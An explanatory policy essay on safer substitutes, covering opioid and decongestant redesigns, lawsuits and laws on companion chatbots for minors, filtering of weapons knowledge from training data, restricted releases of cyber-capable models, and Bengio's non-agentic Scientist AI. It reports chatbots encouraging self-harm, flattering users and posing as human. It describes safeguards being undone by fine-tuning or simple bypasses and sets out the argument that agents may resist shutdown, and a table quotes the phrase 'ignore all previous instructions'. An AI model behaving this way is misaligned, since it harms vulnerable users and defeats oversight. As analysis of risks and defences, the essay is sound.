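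| | 2013 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people attributed to the redesign | 1.7 | 11.6 |
| Increase over the estimated rate without it | 14 per cent | more than 100 per cent |

The 2017 figures are much less certain than the finding about heroin. They rely on the same imaginary state with no OxyContin misuse, and they imply that overdose deaths would have fallen after 2010 without the redesign, which Powell and Pacula admit may come from extrapolating too far. Similar trends before 2010 also cannot rule out a new shock after 2013 that happened to hit the same states. Fentanyl spread first in the East, where dealers sold heroin as a white powder, and only later in the West, where black tar heroin was common. Powell and Pacula reply that general painkiller misuse does not predict the same rise, but this does not show whether geography predicts it.

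### Phenylephrine

Cold remedies failed in the opposite way, because the substitute was safe but did not work. Pseudoephedrine unblocks a stuffy nose, but it can also be used to make methamphetamine. In 2006 the federal Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act moved it behind the pharmacy counter, where buyers have to show identification, sign a log and keep to a monthly limit. To keep products on the open shelves, manufacturers switched many of them to phenylephrine, which is useless for making methamphetamine.

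The FDA had already accepted phenylephrine as a decongestant, mainly on the strength of small, old studies. But the gut breaks down nearly all of a swallowed dose before it reaches the bloodstream. Pharmacists at the University of Florida challenged the drug's effectiveness in 2007, and an advisory panel asked for more research. Later trials found that even several times the usual dose worked no better than a placebo. In September 2023 the FDA's advisers voted 16 to 0 that the evidence did not show that the permitted oral dose works. By then Americans were spending about $1.8 billion a year on products containing it. Colds clear up on their own, so buyers were unlikely to notice that the tablets did nothing.

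The restrictions reduced the number of small American laboratories that relied on cold tablets, but they did not end the supply of methamphetamine. Alpert and colleagues cite studies in which controls on ingredients affected methamphetamine prices only briefly, because producers switched to unregulated ingredients. Large producers in Mexico, using other ingredients, came to dominate the American market. Powell and Pacula describe a surge in overdoses involving methamphetamine and similar stimulants.

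In November 2024 the FDA proposed removing oral phenylephrine from the list of decongestants that companies may sell without individual approval. The proposal is based on effectiveness, not safety, and companies can keep selling the tablets until a final order takes effect. It does not cover phenylephrine nasal sprays, which do work. Customers who want an effective decongestant tablet can still ask a pharmacist for pseudoephedrine.

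## Companion chatbots for minors

A companion chatbot is an AI program that writes to its user as a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character. American courts, legislators and companies are now trying both safer designs and bans, mostly to protect children.

Two deaths prompted much of this activity. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations with characters on Character.AI. Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after talking to ChatGPT, a general assistant not marketed as a companion. Tech Oversight (2026), a campaign group, says chatbots encouraged both boys to harm themselves. It is hard to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, because unhappy teenagers are also more likely to seek out chatbots.

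The families blame the products' design as much as any single message. Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that many Character.AI characters insisted they were real people and that some posed as therapists. Memory, a feature that carries details from one conversation into the next, makes the attachment feel more personal. Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that the feature captures a psychiatric profile of the child and that average daily use exceeds two hours.

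Another target is chatbots' tendency to agree with the user. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so the models learn to flatter, which researchers call sycophancy. This is a nuisance in a homework helper but dangerous when the user is delusional or suicidal. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of a group of suits against OpenAI, including the Raine family's (Murphy 2026, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*). According to the National Law Review, there are twelve suits, and the plaintiffs accuse ChatGPT of reinforcing delusions, endorsing suicidal thoughts and giving people information about how to harm themselves.

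### What a claimant has to show

In American law, a person who claims that a product's design is defective usually has to pass the risk-utility test. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), the claimant must show that the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design that was safer, practical and affordable. The court considers this substitute after the injury, and the claimant has the burden of proof, whereas in European chemicals law the company has to show that no suitable alternative exists.

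*Operational Agency* (2026) explains the test with a formula from a 1947 case. A maker is at fault for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose that a service has a million teenage users and that ten of them a year come to serious harm through it. A system that spots suicidal talk and brings in a human counsellor would prevent half of those cases. If a court values each case at $5 million, the precaution is worth $25 million a year. If it costs $2 million to run, leaving it out is a defect.

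If the system also interrupts many harmless conversations, and the annoyance costs each user the equivalent of $30 a year, the burden rises to $32 million and the claim fails. These numbers are invented, but the parties will mainly fight over the cost of the interruptions. The law firm McGuireWoods asks whether a "safer" algorithmic design is simply a less effective one.

The answer depends on what counts as the same product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, gives the example of a toy gun that fires hard pellets. If the product is defined as a toy gun, one that fires soft pellets or water is a reasonable alternative. If buyers care enough about realism that the court considers only realistic guns, no alternative exists, although the court may still find the design unreasonable in itself. A claimant will therefore define the product broadly, as a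 chatbot, while the company will define it narrowly, as a companion.

The table applies this to the features that the lawsuits blame.

| Feature | Alternative design | What users would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Weak response to suicidal talk | Stop the role-play and refer the user to a crisis line | Very little, if the system rarely misfires |
| Agreement with the user | Train the model to challenge false or dangerous beliefs | Little in an assistant, some warmth in a companion |
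| Claims to be human | A character that admits to being software | Some of the illusion |
| Memory across conversations | Memory off by default for minors | Continuity, which a companion needs |
| Simulated affection | A character that shows none | Most of what a companion is for |
| No age check | Verify ages and exclude minors | Minors lose the product, and adults lose some privacy |

The first two changes leave a recognisable product, but a companion without affection or memory is arguably a different one. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with a less flattering one in August 2025, users reacted as if they had been given a different product. Many objected to losing a personality they had grown fond of, and OpenAI soon restored the old model for paying customers.

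Some courts ask instead whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, so the claimant may not need to show an alternative design. Florida's Supreme Court chose this test in a 2015 asbestos case.

The defect in a chatbot is also hard to identify. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that design-defect law is difficult to apply when harm results from an opaque algorithm, and suggests that courts could hold AI companies liable without proof of fault. Claimants can more easily challenge what surrounds the model. The law firm K&L Gates, in *AI Product Liability* (2026), notes that they increasingly target guardrails, defaults, marketing and the procedure for handing a conversation to a human. This also keeps free speech out of the dispute.

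### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Garcia sued Character.AI's maker, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders had worked at Google and later returned, and Garcia alleged that they first built the underlying model there.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output because users have a right to receive speech. The judge agreed that the company could assert its users' rights but was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. The defendants had compared the output to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything.

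They also argued that Character.AI was a service, to which product liability does not apply. The judge ruled that it was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas in the conversations. Garcia had complained about sexual messages and remarks about suicide, but also about missing age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, and the characters' human mannerisms. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of those design choices.

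That reasoning may not hold when the harm lies in a message praising the user for something dangerous. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) points out that the speech is then the harm, and courts lack a clear basis for separating it from the product. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on the legal scholar Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early rulings like this one might give claimants false hope.

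On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had settled, so the case never tested an alternative design. The defendants also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The ruling that a chatbot app can be a product is therefore one trial judge's view, based on unproven allegations.

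### The state suits against OpenAI

State governments then made the same arguments. Kentucky sued Character.AI in early 2026, the first state action against an AI chatbot according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). On 1 June Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and its suit also named the chief executive, Sam Altman.

The complaint by the Florida Attorney General (2026) has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance. In the design-defect count, the Attorney General argues that ordinary consumers would not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm. The count also proposes two alternative designs, that OpenAI could have built ChatGPT without the harmful features "while still producing a generative AI chatbot", and that it could have listened to its safety researchers and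 kept their teams.

The first proposal describes the product broadly, as the toy-gun example would lead us to expect, but it does little more than remove the harm. Elsewhere the complaint names specific features, such as emotive language, missing age checks and a memory that was on by default, and the state will probably have to show what ChatGPT would be like without them. The second proposal is about running the company better rather than designing a different product.

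In the same count, the state also contends that ChatGPT's dangers, which by OpenAI's own account include human extinction, outweigh any benefit. This is an argument for prohibition, since no redesign would answer it. But the state asks only for damages, penalties of up to $10,000 per wilful violation, proper warnings, and parental consent before OpenAI collects data from children under 13.

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, and that it misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, and that states had used similar consumer-protection claims to win $942 million from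 Meta.

A state bringing a consumer-protection claim does not have to propose an alternative design, because it has to prove deception rather than a defect. But a company can cure a deception by describing its product honestly, without changing it, so the states also want court orders requiring OpenAI to modify ChatGPT. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some of their demands go well beyond ChatGPT and would restrict the development of self-improving AI unless developers can show that it is aligned with human values.

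OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that it wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". In August it had launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger guardrails. Claimants may cite that version to argue that a safer design was feasible, although American rules of evidence limit the use of later improvements to prove an earlier defect.

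### Three kinds of law

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires safeguards for chatbots that can sustain a human-like relationship and meet a user's social needs. Operators must publish a procedure for handling suicidal talk, including referral to a crisis service, and must tell users they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. An injured user can sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater.

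SB 243 leaves simulated affection legal, so it is more like the ventilation hoods in match factories than the new match. Some of its requirements are also weak. If people use Character.AI for a little over two hours a day, as Garcia's figure suggests, most would never reach the three-hour reminder.

On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the product was not foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom objected that it might amount to a total ban for minors. He and the bill's supporters disagreed about whether it was a prohibition or a technology-forcing standard, meaning one that companies could meet within a reasonable time.

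Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the federal GUARD Act in October 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026. The bill would explicitly ban AI companions for minors, require chatbots to tell all users that they are not human, and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), a statement from Hawley's office.

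According to *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* in The Record, civil liberties groups call the bill's wording too broad. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper from a technology-policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that bans and age checks failed on social media and would cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards. Any ban would require age checks, because a company cannot exclude minors without finding out how old all its users are.

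The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products in federal law, settling a question that the defendants disputed in *Garcia*. It would not ban companions or list safeguards. Instead, individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue. PolicyRisk, a legislative tracker, lists four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was dangerous when sold. The bill would also treat risks as probably not obvious to users under 18, which would make it harder for a company to argue that the user knew the danger.

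Commentators disagree about who would bear the burden of proof under the bill. In *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, the advocacy group Public Knowledge reads it as placing the greatest burden on developers, who would have to prove that they had adopted a reasonable alternative design or had another defence. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the burden would stay with the claimant, but a court could infer a defect in some incidents. If Public Knowledge is right, the bill would bring AI closer to the European rule for chemicals. Public Knowledge also doubts that a new law is needed, since existing product law may already cover these harms.

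| | SB 243 | GUARD Act | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Required safeguards | Ban for minors | Liability after harm |
| Can minors use companions? | Yes | No | Yes, at the company's risk |
| Status | In force in California | Approved by a Senate committee, not enacted | Introduced in the Senate, not enacted |

Both federal bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027. Competing bills include the SAFE KIDS Act, introduced in June 2026 by Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff, which would set federal safeguards instead of a ban. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August.

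### Character.AI's replacement

On 29 October 2025, a day after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day. It offered Stories as a replacement, interactive fiction in which the user picks characters and a premise and then chooses how the plot develops. The company also promised new age checks.

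Stories is a substitute, or close to one, for teenagers who used Character.AI to make up adventures, but not for those who wanted someone to talk to. The company apologised to its young users for removing a key feature.

The main risk is that teenagers will switch to less safe chatbots, as people who could no longer crush OxyContin turned to heroin. Demand is high. In a 2025 survey of about 1,000 American teenagers by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, nearly three-quarters had tried an AI companion. Teenagers can still download other companion apps, some with weaker filters, and those with a capable computer can run an open-weight model with no filter. There is little evidence on where Character.AI's young users went. Some may have stopped using companion chatbots, and others may have given a false age to keep using Character.AI.

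Minors who lose access to companion chatbots are most likely to turn to general assistants, which makes those assistants' safeguards more important. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which users attached to a chatbot tend to have. That October it reported that its updated model behaved as intended in 91 per cent of a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent for the previous model. OpenAI chose and scored the tests itself, so they are weak evidence about real conversations. It also estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, or 1.2 million of about 800 million at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so even a small failure rate would affect many people.

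## AI models with weapons-related knowledge removed

Character.AI restricted who could use its product when it closed open-ended chat to teenagers. Developers who worry about biological weapons and computer attacks can instead try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model. Ideally, the result would be an AI equivalent of the sesquisulfide match, a model that does nearly everything the ordinary one does but cannot help with weapons or attacks. The dangerous knowledge is hard to separate out because vaccine makers need to understand viruses as much as weapon makers do, and anyone who can find a flaw in a program can either fix it or exploit it.

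Most developers train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model still contains the dangerous knowledge, and people who can modify the model can often remove the refusals cheaply. Developers have therefore tried leaving the knowledge out, isolating it within the model, and releasing the same model in locked and unlocked versions.

### Deep Ignorance

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some kinds of text contribute far more than others to dangerous abilities. For example, a model trained on virology papers may be better at helping with harmful biology. Filtering removes such text before training starts, so that the model never learns the subject.

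O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch to test filtering hazardous documents out of the training data. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford. Software first searched every document for words on a list that another AI model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. About 92 per cent of the training documents contained fewer than two of those words and passed straight through. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 example documents, could then remove any of the rest that it rated hazardous. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the models.

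All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered text. For the "strong filter" model, the team removed every document the word list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage. For the "weak filter" model, they used the classifier only in the final stage, where they removed 4.96 per cent of the documents. The classifier cleared almost half of what the word list flagged in that stage, so the strong filter probably discarded a lot of harmless biology text.

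The team tested the models' knowledge with an existing multiple-choice exam on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, when random guessing should score 25, so the team kept only the 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version, with 1,076 questions, in which a model never saw the options side by side. On the harder version the filtered models did about as well as chance.

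Filtering barely lowered the models' scores on tests of general ability, which covered common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside biology and medical genetics. A biologist might notice a larger difference than those tests show. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the missing knowledge back. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of tampering, more than ten times as many as models protected by the best earlier methods. The researchers concede that this is still not very much, because an attacker equipped to attempt it could probably continue for longer. They think a shortage of high-quality data may be a bigger obstacle for attackers than computing power or skill.

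The models were also small and deliberately undertrained, and could not compete with others of their size. A filter does not stop a model from using hazardous information that somebody supplies, though a person who has already found the information needs the model less.

Filtering seems to work for facts but not for behaviour. Other researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to push into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be abusive without precise knowledge, whereas technical facts come from a small number of documents that a developer can find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes filtering as more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

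In an extension that failed, the team had an AI model rewrite the sensitive papers with false information, some subtle and some blatant, and trained the filtered models on the result. They hoped that wrong beliefs would last longer than ignorance, but the misinformation often raised the models' exam scores. The team suspects that biology-like text helped the models guess, even when it was wrong.

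### Finer filters and larger models

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Filtering tokens reduced the models' medical ability as much as filtering documents did, while preserving more of the knowledge the researchers wanted to keep. For the largest models, token filtering reduced medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have.

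The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because larger models worry people most. Rathi and Radford also found that they could still train a filtered model to behave properly when users raised the missing subject. A developer might otherwise fear that a model ignorant of a danger could not be taught how to respond to it.

Many developers say they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that no leading developer had given precise details of what it removed or how it checked the result. Practice still varies. Beam's developers, for example, filtered out personal data and sexual material but left filters for specific harms to future work, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

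### Evo 2 and other biological models

Specialised biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences in roughly the way a chatbot learns from text. Scientists use them to predict what a mutation will do or to design new molecules. Developers usually release the weights, and the models are small enough for a university group to run.

The best-known example in biology is Evo 2, a DNA model trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Its developers' tests showed that this made it much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and hardly any worse on other proteins.

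Later tests are less reassuring about how long the protection lasts. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers improved some of the abilities that Evo 2's developers had tried to leave out. It is unclear how much of the lost ability came back, because nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

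Maiwald and colleagues trained models with and without viral proteins in the training data, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In one test, the models ranked mutations by how much they affect a protein, and the rankings were scored against laboratory measurements. A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for models trained with viral proteins and by 0.071, or 36 per cent as much, for models trained without them. On all other proteins, the models trained without viral proteins improved 99 per cent as much as the others.

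For most biologists, the filtered model is a good substitute, but it is a poor one for a scientist who wants to know how a virus might mutate to evade a vaccine.

The loss was also uneven across virus families. One family accounted for about three-quarters of it in one test, and in the mutation test only that family showed a loss the researchers could be confident of. A filter can therefore look effective on average but have little effect for a particular virus.

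Maiwald and colleagues' most important finding is that the lost ability could be restored at small cost, even in the largest model, though the cost rose with model size and the restored models became slightly worse on other proteins. They call filtering moderately effective but not durable, and calculate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would also cost little. Filtering does well in O'Brien and colleagues' comparison with weaker safeguards, but the cost to a capable opponent matters more for a hazard that a few determined people could use.

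### Erasing or confining the knowledge

A developer can also train a model on unfiltered data and then try to remove the dangerous knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with one of the strongest unlearning methods, circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its processing of hazardous material. The two did about equally well on ordinary tests, but circuit breaking wore off quickly once anyone altered the model, even for purposes unrelated to biology. A firm that adapted such a model to its own business could lose the safeguard without noticing. The filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge after the same changes.

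Circuit breaking covered one weakness of filtering by making the models worse at using hazardous information that a user supplied. Models with both safeguards did best overall, though none withstood every attack the team tried.

In a newer technique, the developer trains the model so that hazardous knowledge collects in a small, chosen set of parameters, then deletes those parameters before release. Maiwald and colleagues point out that this yields two models, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. With filtering, a company would have to train twice to serve both vaccine laboratories and the public.

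O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that a company that keeps a model on its own servers could filter the model's training data, then let only trusted customers connect the model to a library of the missing material. The sensitive information would stay in a database, where the company could control access to it.

### Fable and Mythos

Researchers have tested these methods mainly on biology and medicine. Knowledge of how to attack computers is probably harder to filter out, because such attacks draw on ordinary programming skill, which customers pay for. The American company Anthropic has dealt with this by selling one model in two forms.

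In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on software without human help. The company gave it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. At first it thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Less than three months later it released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it to hack infrastructure or get sensitive biological information.

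The current pair, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Mythos lacks those safeguards (Gangwar, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*) and is for organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which have to apply through one of two verification programmes. The two models cost the same.

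Fable still contains the dangerous knowledge, so the public's protection depends on safeguards around the model and on Anthropic keeping its weights secret. A security firm or a vaccine laboratory can still get the full benefit of that knowledge, which a filtered model could not offer. The verification programmes resemble the conditional permission that let some reactors go on buying bomb-grade uranium, except that Mythos customers do not have to promise to switch when a safer alternative becomes available.

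In Anthropic's own tests, simple techniques for getting round safeguards failed against its protected Claude models. O'Brien and colleagues think such safeguards are unlikely to stop every attack.

### How much hazard was there to remove?

Model developers often measure biological danger with exams, and AI models now beat many experts on them. But exams cannot show whether a model would help an untrained person in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

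The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had minimal laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to work on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were not taught how to do the tasks. They were randomly assigned to use either the ordinary internet (76 people) or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safeguards switched off (77 people).

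Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. With only nine successes, the trial could have detected only a very large difference. The result is statistically compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

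The models gave good step-by-step instructions for routine procedures but often got technical details wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Novices gain much more from AI when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with AI answered over 17 per cent of the questions correctly, and people with only the internet answered about 5 per cent correctly. Accuracy rose a little more than threefold, and the headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. AI made no real difference on one of the tests, which asked for long written answers about virology.

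Leaving weapons-related knowledge out of a mid-2025 model would therefore have made little difference to a novice working in a lab. It might make more difference to someone with some training. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people with basic university biology may benefit more from the models than novices do because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Models have improved a great deal since the trial, and no comparable laboratory trial has tested the current ones.

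The danger is easier to see in cybersecurity, where an attacker doesn't need a laboratory or manual skill. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, reports that the selected organisations with access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Attackers with the same model could have found many of them too.

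### How far behind the unrestricted models are

People whom Fable refuses can look for an open-weight model without safeguards. How long the refusal matters therefore depends on how far those models lag behind closed models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a broad index of ability. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights were released on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had been released. The measured gap therefore depends partly on the date of measurement. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap to the true frontier could be larger.

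The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in overall ability in the first part of 2026. In cybersecurity, the gap seems to be wider. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares closed models with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI, the British government institute, ran its own tests of earlier models for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

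| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability, best American open-weight model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |

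AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so its figures suggest that the open-weight models are catching up. Barry's later estimate is at the top of AISI's 2026 range but comes from different tests, so it doesn't show whether the gap is shrinking.

Z.ai's models also come with few restrictions. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks it was given by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of its successor, GLM-5.3, 64 to 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains from the comparison, but SaferAI's result also suggests that Z.ai's safeguards are weak.

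### What a few months buy

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open-weight progress had made it pointless to debate who should have Mythos. The Five Eyes intelligence-sharing partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had just warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. Uren was early, since by AISI's measure the best open-weight models were then still four to seven months behind. Fasano and colleagues did not report an open-weight model with abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos Preview until the end of September, about five months after Anthropic announced it.

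Defenders used those five months to find the 10,000 vulnerabilities. Somebody then has to write a repair, and everyone who runs the software has to install it, which can take longer than five months. Still, the delay did some good that the arrival of GLM-5.3 does not undo.

Anthropic has meanwhile moved on to Mythos 5.2, so the pattern could repeat. Each restricted release keeps the newest abilities away from most attackers for only a few months, and its value depends on how much defenders get done in that time.

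A head start of that length helps less in biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a new vaccine takes far longer to develop, test and give to people. If an open-weight model ever gives a novice substantial help with a pathogen, a few months' delay will have provided little protection.

Some users will switch to another model, as some people switched to other opioids when OxyContin became hard to crush. A safer model probably does stop curious or impulsive users, who will not bother to look for another. The safeguards are meant for the few people who would plan an attack, but those people have the most reason to look for an alternative.

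Filtering would matter most in open-weight models, because their developers cannot monitor users or withdraw the product. A national rule would have limited reach. If the United States required American developers to filter their open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still be available, and by Raschka's figures it is about three months ahead of the best American open-weight model. The ozone treaty addressed the same problem with a trade ban when about 15 manufacturers made the chemicals, but anyone can copy model weights.

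Even a worldwide rule would leave GLM-5.3 in circulation, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Its usefulness to attackers should fade as software companies use newer models to repair the flaws it can find. A model that could explain how to make a pathogen would stay dangerous for much longer.

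## Non-agentic AI as a replacement for superintelligence

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has proposed a substitute for the superintelligent agents that leading companies are trying to build. His Scientist AI would answer questions and make predictions, perhaps better than any human, but would not pursue goals.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the danger from AI lies in its goals. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and gains resources, so a capable enough agent would have a reason to resist being switched off, whatever task people gave it. Current training could also instil goals that nobody intended, because models first learn to imitate human writing, which often shows people protecting themselves and deceiving others, and are then rewarded for answers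 that people like. The researchers say that nobody knows how likely a disaster is, and argue for caution because it could be irreversible.

LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio launched in 2025, divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances in *The Scientist AI*. Affordances are the things a system is able to do in the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be highly intelligent but has almost none. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence and restrict the other two.

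### How Scientist AI would work

Because an ordinary language model learns by predicting text, it will produce a false claim if enough people have written it. LawZero would first rewrite the training text, using software to record measurements, computational results and proven theorems as facts, and everything else as something somebody said. The table's examples come from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* and the technical paper behind it.

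| Original text | What the training data would record | What the system would have to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A measured average temperature for Zagreb in 2024 | The temperature, as a fact | Nothing, since the fact is known |
| A Flat Earth Society page claiming that the Earth accelerates upwards | That the society made this claim in 2025 | Whether the Earth accelerates upwards |
| "Red is the best color" | That a certain person said so | Why the person said so |
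| "Ignore all previous instructions" | That somebody wrote these words | Why somebody wrote them |

LawZero would then train a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. For a statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, it might return 0.05. The number should approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probability that remains after weighing every theory by how well it explains the evidence. For a single claim X and a single report about it, the rule is

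P(X given the report) = P(report if X is true) × P(X) ÷ P(report)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a herbal remedy has a 10 per cent chance of working before anyone looks at the evidence. Its seller would advertise it whether or not it worked, so the probability stays at 10 per cent after one advertisement or a thousand copies of it. Suppose also that an independent trial would report success 80 per cent of the time if the remedy worked and 5 per cent of the time if it did not. A reported success would then raise the probability to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.045), or 64 per cent. A model that learned by imitation would be more likely to repeat the advertisement the more often it appeared in the training data.

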